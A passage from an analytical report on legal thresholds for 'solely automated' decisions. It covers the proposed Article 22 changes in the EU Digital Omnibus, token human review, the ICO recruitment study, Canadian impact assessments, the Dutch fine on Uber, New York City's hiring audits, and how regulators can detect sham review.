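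Lawmakers can also reduce the harm a yes-or-no test does in borderline cases by changing the legal consequences of a yes. The British reform did this by replacing most of the ban on solely automated decisions with safeguards. The European Commission has attempted a more limited change.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating document from the institution where member states' governments meet, reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. The new wording would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule allowing organisations to take such decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied. The Commission also added that an automated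 decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It said the changes would provide greater legal certainty.

*GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two forms can allow the same decisions. For example, a ban on lending except to adults has the same effect as a permission to lend only to adults. The form can still affect how courts read the conditions, because they tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The CJEU had settled only in 2023 that Article 22 was a prohibition in principle, and new wording could have reopened that dispute.

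The change to the contract exception was more substantial. The lender in version A has a weak claim to that exception today, because officers could read its refusals instead. Under the Commission's wording, that option would no longer count against the lender. According to the preamble, the lender would still have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems.

In February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, responded with a joint opinion. In their press release, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they asked for clarification of the changes to Article 22 to make them "meaningful and legally sound". They listed this among the points that needed fine-tuning, but strongly urged lawmakers to reject a separate change to the definition of personal data.

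The Council's negotiators first removed the Commission's changes to Article 22, which would have left the article as it was. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi welcomed the deletion and recommended against reopening the article. But a new draft in April included a narrower change. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), several governments had asked for a text that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The April draft kept both, but its preamble stated that a solely automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if software was not the only way to make it. A further draft from the Council of the EU (2026) in May kept that point and restored a reference to the individual's right not to be subject to such decisions.

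A preamble helps courts to interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, therefore criticised the Council's approach to the whole package, which it said shortened the binding text, lengthened the preamble and gave more power to interpret the law to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The criticism is partly justified for the contract exception. A sentence in Article 22 itself would give a lender more certainty, although a clear statement in the preamble would make the authorities' present strict reading much harder to maintain.

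The member states agreed their overall negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's negotiations have paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording.

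The Commission's proposal and the Council's April and May drafts concern when an organisation may make solely automated decisions. They do not define "solely", specify what a reviewer has to do, or clarify what counts as a decision, which the Dutch respondents had asked about. A lender would be more certain about one exception, but no more certain about how much human involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated.

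A wider contract exception would nevertheless make the threshold less important to lenders. The lender in version B now has a strong reason to claim that its clerk's ten-second check is meaningful, because it may otherwise have to stop making decisions this way. If it could rely on the contract exception, it could admit that the check was a formality and provide the safeguards. Its applicants would gain a right to human review that the lender might otherwise dispute, but applicants in version A would lose most of the protection of the ban.

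## Whether a threshold encourages token review

If a regulator accepts the clerk's ten-second check in version B as meaningful, the lender no longer has to provide any safeguards. In the avoidance argument, critics of yes-or-no tests object that this rewards token review. An organisation decides how much time, training and authority to give its reviewers, all of which cost money. If its duties end at a threshold, it has a reason to provide just enough human involvement to cross it, or only the appearance of enough.

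Providing the minimum required review is very different from faking it. If the law requires ten minutes, an employer that raises its reviewers' time from four minutes to ten has complied, even if its only aim was to avoid the safeguards. An employer that allows four minutes but records ten leaves its applicants with neither a proper review nor the safeguards.

### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) gives three cases of what he calls "quasi-automation", in which software runs the whole process except that a person rubber-stamps the result.

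In a partly self-driving car, the person behind the wheel is supposed to take over when something goes wrong. Studies that Wagner cites found that drivers typically need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 280 metres in 10 seconds, so a driver can do little in a sudden emergency. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for accidents.

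At some borders, software analyses airline booking records and social media data to estimate how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals. Police officers can in theory ignore the result. Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, based partly on conversations with people who know the system. One reason he gives is that the police use the searches to test and adjust the software. He also cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that guards doing ordinary passport checks have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He doubts that officers get much longer to assess what the software suggests. If the software picks out the wrong person, the officer is liable for the search, not the developers.

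The remaining case is content moderation at Facebook. When users complain about a post, an algorithm decides whether a moderator sees it. The moderators are badly paid and have a few seconds for each item, and another algorithm checks their answers for consistency. Wagner suggests that Facebook employs them partly to give the impression that people are in charge. He adds that the GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, so a company could conceivably avoid it by adding a person to the process.

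Only the Facebook case involves a threshold of the kind in Article 22, and Wagner describes what a company could do in that case, not what Facebook did. He accepts that Facebook may also need moderators for work that software cannot yet do. The other two cases involve a person for reasons unrelated to a threshold, since the law typically required a driver in the car and somebody has to carry out a border search. The three cases are good evidence that people in such processes often have little real influence, but weaker evidence that thresholds are the cause.

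According to openparliament.ca, a witness who claimed to have written the paper on quasi-automation told Canadian parliamentarians that somebody looks at the software's decision for three to five seconds. The witness said the real reason for this human stamp is to evade legal regulations and human rights principles. Evidence of such a motive might come from a company's internal documents, or from a sudden rise in the number of hurried reviewers after a threshold took effect.

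### What a false claim saves

The form of a rule affects how much a firm can gain by lying. Suppose the safeguards cost a firm £6 per decision, a reviewer's time costs 50 pence a minute, and the safeguards stop applying once a reviewer has spent ten minutes on a file. If the reviewer spends nine minutes, the firm saves £6 by claiming ten.

Now suppose the law is graded, so that the cost of the safeguards falls by 50 pence for every minute of review and reaches zero at twelve minutes. The safeguards cost the firm £1.50 at nine minutes and £1 at ten, so the same false claim now saves only 50 pence. But a firm that does no review and claims a full one saves £6 under either law.

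| Minutes given | Minutes claimed | Saving with a threshold at ten | Saving with the graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | £6.00 | £0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | £6.00 | £2.50 |
| 3 | 4 | Nothing | £0.50 |
| 0 | 12 | £6.00 | £6.00 |

Grading therefore weakens the incentive to exaggerate near the threshold, but not the incentive to invent a review. It also creates a small incentive to exaggerate elsewhere. If a firm spends three minutes on each review, claiming four gains it nothing under the threshold but saves it 50 pence a decision under the scale, or £500 a month if it makes 1,000 decisions a month.

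The change near the threshold still matters, because a firm can more easily pass off nine minutes as ten than invent a whole review. Its reviewers did open the files, and the missing minute may go unnoticed. A scale removes most of the reward for such small exaggerations, so it is more useful if they are the most common kind. It changes very little if most firms that cheat do almost no review, like the lender in version B. That lender's ten-second checks cost about £83 a month at these prices and save it £6,000 in safeguards as long as nobody challenges them.

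A law can reduce the reward for inventing a review by making some safeguards unconditional. Suppose notice and an explanation account for £2 of the £6, and the firm owes them however long its reviewers take. Inventing a review then saves £4 instead of £6. This works with either a threshold or a scale, because the reward depends on how much of the protection a firm can escape.

### The ICO's study of recruitment

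In *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, the ICO looked at how employers judge their own reviewers. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers used software to score written applications, interview answers and behavioural games, mostly for early-career roles or roles with many applicants.

Most of the employers thought their tools supported decisions without making them. They generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand, and regarded this as meaningful human involvement. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates ranked near the bottom.

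In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

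One recruitment process can therefore contain both kinds of decision. Suppose there are 200 green, 300 amber and 500 red candidates, and the manager properly considers all the green ones and 100 of the amber ones. The manager has decided those 300 cases. If the manager rejects the other 700 because of their colour rating, those decisions are solely automated. The ICO's approach supports looking at each refusal separately in version C, where the officer reads only the borderline files. It also shows a weakness in the employers' arrangements, since the candidates most likely to be rejected were the least likely to get a manager's attention.

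The time it takes to read every application helps to explain this. The ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the report, gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. Ten minutes for each application would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a full year's work for one person. Some employers intended to take their processing outside the rules on automated decisions. Among them, the ICO observed a tension between efficiency and meaningful review, which was most noticeable when they rejected people.

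Other findings point to honest mistakes. Many employers did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not set up the required safeguards or properly told candidates about the software's logic. Yet many already had standard procedures for candidates to contest a recruitment decision and get a person to intervene. An employer that had added token reviewers to save the cost of appeals would probably not offer appeals. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely, and so did not claim that a person had reviewed the candidates.

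An employer that wrongly claims human review affects applicants in much the same way whether it is mistaken or lying, because the safeguards are missing either way. The difference matters to lawmakers because clearer rules may correct a mistake but will not stop an employer that knows its review is a sham. A vague threshold makes mistakes easier, because an employer can sincerely describe a glance at a dashboard as review.

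The ICO did not audit the employers in the study, and those willing to talk to a regulator may be more careful than the rest. It also did not examine what happened to candidates as a result. The employers' evidence predates the British reform of February 2026, which gave employers less to lose by admitting that software rejects people, so the study cannot show whether more of them now admit it. The study included no employers under a graded law, so it cannot show that a scale would have produced more honest descriptions.

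### How a threshold can produce real review

The avoidance argument leaves out firms that respond to a threshold by meeting it. In the invented example, an honest firm pays £6 a decision if nobody reviews the file and £10.50 if somebody spends nine minutes on it, because it must pay for both the review and the safeguards. At ten minutes the safeguards no longer apply, and it pays only £5. The cheapest lawful choice is therefore a real ten-minute review, which the firm would have no financial reason to provide if the safeguards applied however long the review took.

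On the graded scale, an honest firm has no financial reason to add review. It pays £6 in total for any review from zero to twelve minutes, because each minute costs as much as it saves. Lawmakers could give it a reason by cutting the cost of the safeguards by 60 pence for each minute of review, so that each real minute saved the firm 10 pence overall. But a firm that falsely claimed a minute would save the full 60 pence, because it would not pay for the review. Any reward large enough to make a firm pay for real review is therefore worth more to a firm that only claims to provide it.

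The threshold works this way only if the safeguards cost more than the review. Ten minutes of review cost £5, so if the safeguards cost £4, an honest firm would provide them and leave the decision to software. Making £2 of the safeguards unconditional has the same effect, because a reviewed decision would then cost the firm £7 and an unreviewed one £6. This measure makes lying less rewarding, but it can also make real review less attractive. That is acceptable where a hearing on request protects applicants well enough, but not where they need somebody to consider the case before the decision harms them.

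Wagner suggests that if the law sets minimum standards below which a reviewer no longer shields an organisation from liability, employers could give reviewers more time, proper training and greater influence. He also expects this to improve reviewers' working conditions. He accepts that reviewers might become less relevant once they can no longer offer this protection, so some employers might stop using them.

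The ICO now expects British employers whose managers rely only on scores either to apply the safeguards or to ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations. This is evidence that employers respond to regulatory pressure, but the figure does not show how many improved their reviews, added safeguards or changed something else.

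Supporters of a threshold can also reply that token review already does not count as human involvement under the law in both the EU and Britain. Wagner's claim that the rules for purely automated decisions do not apply to rubber-stamped ones is therefore too strong, especially as he quotes the European guidelines' warning against a "token gesture". The lender in version B probably still has its duties under these rules and is failing to perform them.

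This is a good answer to the objection that the law permits token review, but a weaker answer to the objection that the law encourages it. A firm can still save money by breaking a rule if nobody finds out, and the size of the saving depends on where the duties end. The strength of the reply in practice therefore depends on detection and fines. The reply also does not address reviewers who barely meet the standard. If a law specifies ten minutes, a firm can give every file exactly ten minutes, whether it needs three or thirty.

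### Whether Canadian departments manipulate their levels

A graded law can also be avoided, because somebody has to decide which level applies. Canada is a useful case because federal departments assess their own systems. Under an earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, the senior official responsible for a program was normally also responsible for assessing its software. The Canadian levels measure a system's likely impact rather than human involvement, so the case can show only whether organisations rate themselves honestly when a lower level means less work.

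Departments have something to gain from a lower impact score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires an outside review only at level II and above. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a level I employment insurance system, produced under earlier rules, listed no requirements for training, continuity planning or approval. At the boundary between levels II and III, a lower score can save a department the cost of having a person make every final decision.

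The known levels are not enough to show manipulation. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the immigration department's reply to a parliamentary inquiry, covers seven published assessments, and the first five in its list are all at level II. The department would produce such a list whether it wanted to stay just below level III or its systems really had moderate effects. A department that only wanted to save work would also have tried for level I.

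Percentage scores would be a better test. If departments adjusted their answers to avoid level III, many systems would score 49 or 50 per cent and suspiciously few 51 or 52. Researchers would have to compare the scores before the 15 per cent deduction for reducing risk, because that deduction legitimately moves some systems to a lower level. They would also need many more assessments than the 22 that Canadian agencies had published by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024).

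Kaye interviewed two of the officials who oversee the assessments and reports uneven quality but no deliberate manipulation. IT departments often ran the early assessments, and one official suggested that technical staff might be ill-equipped to judge effects on people's rights. Departments did not have to work with the oversight team, although the official said their assessments tended to be better when they did. A score can therefore be too low simply because the people answering the questions missed a risk.

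The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* lists one goal as to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. The Secretariat's presentation on the same review proposed aligning the assessment questions with their intent and with how people interpreted them in practice. The Government of Canada then added more detailed questions to the tool in June 2025. These changes suggest that departments had misunderstood some questions and that officials wanted firmer evidence of compliance, but neither proves that departments cheated.

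Peer review can catch a score that is too low. When data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry reviewed an immigration model that sorts work permit applications, one of their aims was to validate the immigration department's own impact assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. But a department that wrongly rates its system at level I avoids peer review, so the systems with the most misleading scores may be the least likely to be reviewed.

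Departments can also fail to assess a system. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported in 2021 that only two tools had completed the formal assessment. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the 409 systems in the federal AI register released in November 2025. The gap between 409 systems and 22 assessments is weak evidence that departments skipped required assessments, because the figures come from different years and most of the systems probably needed no assessment. Of the 409 systems, 86 per cent were for internal use, in tasks such as summarising documents, and 44 per cent were still in development.

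The register is more useful as evidence about token review. Das and colleagues found that authority formally stayed with human decision-makers, but that the register's entries rarely explained how staff learnt to interpret the software's output or recognise its failures. Readers usually cannot tell whether an official who appears to be in charge has the time and training to disagree with the software.

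Canadian departments may also have token reviewers, even though adding a reviewer does not exempt them from the directive. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a case in which the reasons for a refusal had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. He thought this raised legitimate concerns about whether anybody had really reviewed it. The timestamps are not conclusive, since an officer might have read the file earlier and let the software record everything at the end. But if nobody reviewed the application, a wish to escape the directive cannot be the reason, and pressure to process applications quickly is a more likely cause.

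## Proving a breach and enforcing the rule

In the earlier example, where safeguards cost £6 per decision, the lender in version B saves about £71,000 a year by passing off its clerk's ten-second checks as human decisions. For the practice to lose money on average, the fine must exceed £7.1 million if the chance of a fine is 1 per cent a year, or £710,000 if it is 10 per cent. The chance of a fine depends largely on whether anyone can prove what the clerk did.

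### What a regulator or applicant has to prove

Under Article 22, a dispute over one of this lender's refusals will usually be about the clerk's role in the decision, whereas disputes under other kinds of rule will raise different questions.

| Kind of rule | What must be proved about the person's role | What must be proved about the lender's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Nobody was meaningfully involved in this refusal | No exception applied, or a safeguard was missing |
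| Low threshold, as in Colorado's new law | Nothing, if the software materially influenced the refusal | A notice or explanation was missing |
| Graded scale of involvement | Which level the review reached | A duty attached to that level was not met |
| Proportionate oversight, as in Article 14 of the AI Act | What oversight there was | It was too weak for the risk |

Applicants can prove a breach most easily under a low threshold, because they only have to show that the lender relied on a score and sent no notice. If a graded law sets a minimum duty for all automated decisions, a breach of that duty is just as easy to prove. But if the law reserves hearings for decisions with the lowest levels of human involvement, an applicant who wants a hearing still has to prove how little the reviewer did.

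The lender holds nearly all the evidence about whether anyone reviewed the file, while the applicant has little more than a refusal letter. Applicants can ask for their own data under the GDPR, and the answer may include the score. But on the Amsterdam court's reading, they can demand an explanation of the logic only if the decision was solely automated. An applicant may therefore have to prove that nobody reviewed the file in order to get information that would help to prove it.

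The burden of proof can make up for some of this. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, and three of the Uber drivers won in 2023 because the company could not show what its reviewers had done. To impose a fine, a regulator needs more than missing records. Under guidelines that the EDPB adopted in September 2026 and opened for consultation, it must also find that the organisation broke the rule intentionally or negligently.

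Lawmakers could go further and presume that a decision was solely automated unless the organisation produces a record of the review. The EU's new product liability directive does something similar for defective products. As Bauer notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), it includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it would not help someone whose loan application failed. A similar presumption for loans would force the lender in version B to produce the timestamps showing its ten-second reviews or lose the case, although a dishonest lender could still falsify them to show longer reviews.

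### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took to the French authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

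The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate a fare. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB.

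Uber disputes important parts of this account and has appealed. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that its policies included human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud and everyone deactivated in other years, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million, greatly overstates the amount per affected driver. The Dutch authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

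The case shows that a yes-or-no test can support a very large fine when a regulator finds that nobody reviewed the decisions. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the 4 per cent maximum. It adds that the published summary does not split the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for the lack of human review.

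The fine is much less informative about weak review. The Amsterdam court called the work of employees in Krakow little more than symbolic, but those employees had reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud. The published findings on fraud cover only temporary deactivations, for which the authority found no reviewer. A lender whose clerk spends ten seconds on each file therefore learns little from the fine about its own risk. The case is also not an argument against graded scales, because a scale would put these temporary deactivations at its lowest level, where a breach would be just as clear.

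It also took six years. CNIL received the complaint in 2020, and the fine came about four years after the period the authority had investigated. The same complaint also led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending data outside the EU, so the authority was not working on this question alone. But a driver who lost an income in 2019 could not have waited for the result. The fine does not compensate drivers either, and Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them, is preparing a class action.

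### What an organisation's records can show

A regulator that suspects token review can ask for timestamps, which show the longest time a reviewer could have spent on a file. Ten seconds is too short to read a loan application, but twenty minutes does not prove that anybody read it, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. More detailed logs can show which documents the reviewer opened and whether they saw the score first.

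Written instructions can show that reviewers were under pressure, such as from a daily target or a limit on overrides. They are weaker evidence that reviewers were free to disagree, and Uber's written protocols did not satisfy the Amsterdam court. Training records are better evidence that reviewers attended training than that they became skilled. Most of these records are therefore more useful for proving that a review was inadequate than that it was good.

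A careful reviewer may also trust the software too much. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, called automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that one decision will rarely be enough to prove a breach of that duty, because an officer may agree with a wrong score for a good reason. Psychologists usually establish a bias by running experiments and collecting many decisions, which would be slow and expensive after a dispute had begun.

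Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the most practical method for now. A psychologist could examine the reviewers' workload, the warnings they received and the timestamps of their decisions, then judge whether the conditions made automation bias likely. This is a sensible use of the records, but it produces an opinion about the conditions more than a finding about one applicant's file. The company would probably hire its own expert, and courts would have to choose between the two opinions.

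Experts may not agree on the correct outcome either. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a developer that treats a selection process as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the process fails the developer's test, yet selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may have trusted the software too much, or may have reasonably judged that the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

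### Why override rates mislead

Override rates, which compliance advisers often recommend as a sign of real review, can support opposite conclusions when used alone. Together with access to the underlying data and time per review, they do reveal more than a written policy, as the software vendor Privacy Track tells employers in its blog post *Automated Recruitment*.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the software's errors and never overturns a correct decision. The expected number of overrides is then the number of cases times the software's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases for this reviewer and for an inattentive one who catches only 6 per cent of errors.

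| Software's error rate | Errors made | Share caught | Expected overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 6% | 3 | 47 |

A regulator that sees three overrides cannot tell whether an attentive reviewer is checking good software or an inattentive one is letting 47 errors through. It would also need the software's error rate, which the lender may not know. The number of overrides also varies by chance. A reviewer with a 60 per cent chance of catching each of five errors makes exactly three overrides only about 35 per cent of the time, and one or none about 9 per cent of the time.

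As in the earlier model of review, real reviewers also overturn some correct decisions, so all three overrides might be mistakes. An employer that knows its regulator looks at override rates could tell reviewers to change a few results each month. A legal minimum override rate of, say, 1 per cent would be worse, because a reviewer of very accurate software might have to overturn correct decisions to reach it.

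### Planting known errors

A regulator can measure the reviewer directly with invented applications, as suggested earlier. Suppose it plants 50 wrong refusals among the lender's real ones and the officer catches 30. The estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives:

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50)

That is a range of about 46 to 74 per cent. If the officer had caught only three of the 50, the range would have been roughly 2 to 16 per cent. The test can therefore distinguish between the two reviewers who each made three overrides, whatever the software's real error rate. At twenty minutes a file, the 50 files take about 17 hours, or 5 per cent of the time that version D's officers spend each month.

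A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 planted errors, so the regulator should also plant files with correct results and count how many the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, because an officer who spots an age entered as 200 may still miss an income entered under the wrong year. Officers who know when the test will happen may read more carefully that week. Planted errors work best where a file has a clear answer, and they would not show whether a shortlist of three women and four men is fair.

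A good measurement can settle the legal question only if the law specifies how good a reviewer must be. If reviewers had to catch at least half of all errors, a score of 30 out of 50 would leave doubt, because the range extends down to 46 per cent. If the result were still 60 per cent, the regulator would need at least 93 planted errors to put the whole range above 50 per cent. A finely graded scale would require still more planted errors. If the duties changed at every ten percentage points, the 50-error test's range of 46 to 74 per cent would cover parts of four steps.

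### New York City's missing audits

All these methods depend on the regulator knowing which organisations to examine. That can be difficult under New York City's hiring law, because only employers covered by the law must publish annual bias audits, and coverage depends partly on how much weight an employer gives the software's output.

*Null Compliance*, a study of the law's first months, relied on 155 student investigators acting as job seekers. As *Null Compliance* (2024) reports, they checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Those figures look like evidence of mass disobedience, but an employer without a published audit may have:

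- used no hiring software, or none that the law covers;
- given the software's output too little weight for the law to apply;
- sent candidates the notice by email or post, or published the audit somewhere hard to find;
- been unaware of the law, or still been looking for an auditor; or
- completed an audit and decided to keep it private.

Some of these employers broke the law and others did not, but the students had no power to demand the facts that would show which. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the law required a missing audit. The 18 published audits would represent a compliance rate of 90 per cent if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 9 per cent if it covered 200.

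This happens because employers have a duty to publish only above a threshold, and that threshold lies inside their own process. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as "unfettered". An employer's opinion does not legally settle whether it is covered, but few people are in a position to contradict it.

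Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported that the selection rates for different groups met the 80 per cent rule of thumb used in American discrimination cases. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The audits are also hard to compare because the city's rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

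New York's regulator has legal powers that students lack, but it made little use of its position. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

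The department also relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached it. It has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Those steps would be more useful than rereading the published audits, because a demonstration can show how a recruiter uses a score. The Comptroller's 17 findings concern employers that had published something, so they do not show how many of those that published nothing broke the law.

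A lower threshold would reduce this problem. If every employer that used scoring software had to say so, an investigator could compare the statements with a vendor's customer list, without having to find out how much each recruiter relied on the scores. When an employer made no statement, it would still be unclear whether it used no software or had failed to disclose it. The city could remove that doubt by requiring a short declaration from all large employers, but many firms with nothing to report would then have to file one.

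### Whether organisations can foresee a fine

Legal certainty also applies to penalties. The EDPB's September guidelines give data protection authorities five steps for deciding whether to fine. An authority checks whether the law allows a fine for the breach, identifies who is liable, looks for intent or negligence, weighs aggravating and mitigating factors, and considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Authorities will generally not fine a minor breach, but there is a strong presumption in favour of fining anything more serious.

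These steps make the outcome fairly predictable for version A, where the lender knows nobody looks at the files. They help less with a lender whose trained officer spends six minutes on each file. If no court or regulator has said whether six minutes is enough, the lender can argue that it made a reasonable mistake and was not negligent. A vague duty of "proportionate oversight" makes that argument even easier. Clearer guidance therefore helps regulators as well as companies, since a lender that ignores a specific warning has less of an excuse.

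The amount an organisation eventually pays is harder to predict. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge, though many of those challenges may fail. Fines are also rare. The Dutch authority imposed them in 0.03 per cent of its cases between 2018 and 2023, although most of those cases did not involve automated decisions. A company that saves money by faking human reviews may reasonably expect never to be fined.

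Bauer uses a formal model to explain why weak proof calls for larger penalties. The model concerns contracts, not regulators' fines. A provider sells work produced with AI and tells its customer that capable people can take over if the AI fails. The customer cannot check this, so the provider backs the claim by promising to pay a fixed sum if the work fails. If the work is worth *v* and the customer can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the promised sum must be at least *v*/*θ* to compensate the customer on average. For work worth £10,000 and a 50% chance of proof, the sum must be at least £20,000.

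The promise must also be affordable for the provider and enforceable in court. If courts will enforce only the actual loss of £10,000, the promise can work only if proof is certain. English courts can enforce more than the loss if the sum is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the customer. Bauer suggests that keeping people able to take over from AI could be such an interest, but that courts would recognise it only if larger promises already separated good providers from bad ones. Those larger promises themselves depend on courts enforcing them.

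The model can therefore settle in two states, one in which courts enforce larger sums and good providers can distinguish themselves, and one in which courts enforce only compensation and the promises reveal nothing about a provider's quality. A long enough loss of insurance can push the market into the compensation-only state, where it may remain even after insurers return. The model depends on courts accepting an argument that, as Bauer acknowledges, no known court has accepted. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated the model's main values from legal sources instead of estimating them from data.

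The simple relation between proof and penalty is more useful here than the model's account of courts. Suppose a lender saves £71,000 from a breach and the regulator investigates every lender. The regulator can prove that there was no review half the time, but can prove token review only a tenth of the time. A fine of £142,000 would remove the gain from having no reviewer, but token review would require a fine of £710,000. Regulators would find that difference hard to justify, because having a clerk glance at each file seems less wrong than having no reviewer. Better records would be fairer than a fivefold fine, since they raise the chance of proof.

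### Records and remedies under a graded law

Supporters of graded scales can argue that such laws would produce those records. If a lender's duties vary with human involvement, the lender has to record that involvement for every decision, including the ones in version D. A regulator could then notice, before any applicant complained, that the average review had fallen from twenty minutes to two over a year. A lender that believes it falls outside Article 22 has less reason to keep detailed logs, though the 2023 Uber ruling makes it risky not to keep them. However, detailed logging also puts the reviewers under close surveillance.

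A scale could also help a regulator match the remedy to the failure. In version C, the regulator could order the lender to have somebody read the 850 unread files, which would take about 283 hours at twenty minutes each, without requiring other changes to the process. If a notice was missing, an order to send it might be enough.

Neither advantage requires a graded scale. Lawmakers could keep a yes-or-no test for the safeguards and still require records of every automated decision. The GDPR already lets authorities choose among warnings, reprimands, orders, bans and fines, so they can vary the remedy even though Article 22 has a single threshold. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

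A scale also gives regulators more to inspect. Suppose a country has 20 lenders like versions A and B and 200 like version D, and its regulator can carry out ten thorough inspections a year. If only the 20 have special duties and the regulator knows who they are, it can visit each one every two years. If all 220 have duties, visiting them all takes 22 years. The regulator could concentrate on lenders that report little human involvement, but then a dishonest lender could avoid inspection by overstating its human involvement. A yes-or-no test has the same weakness, because the regulator must check some of the 200 to learn whether they really resemble version D. The extra work under a scale comes mainly from checking how each lender performs its duties, once the regulator has established which duties apply.

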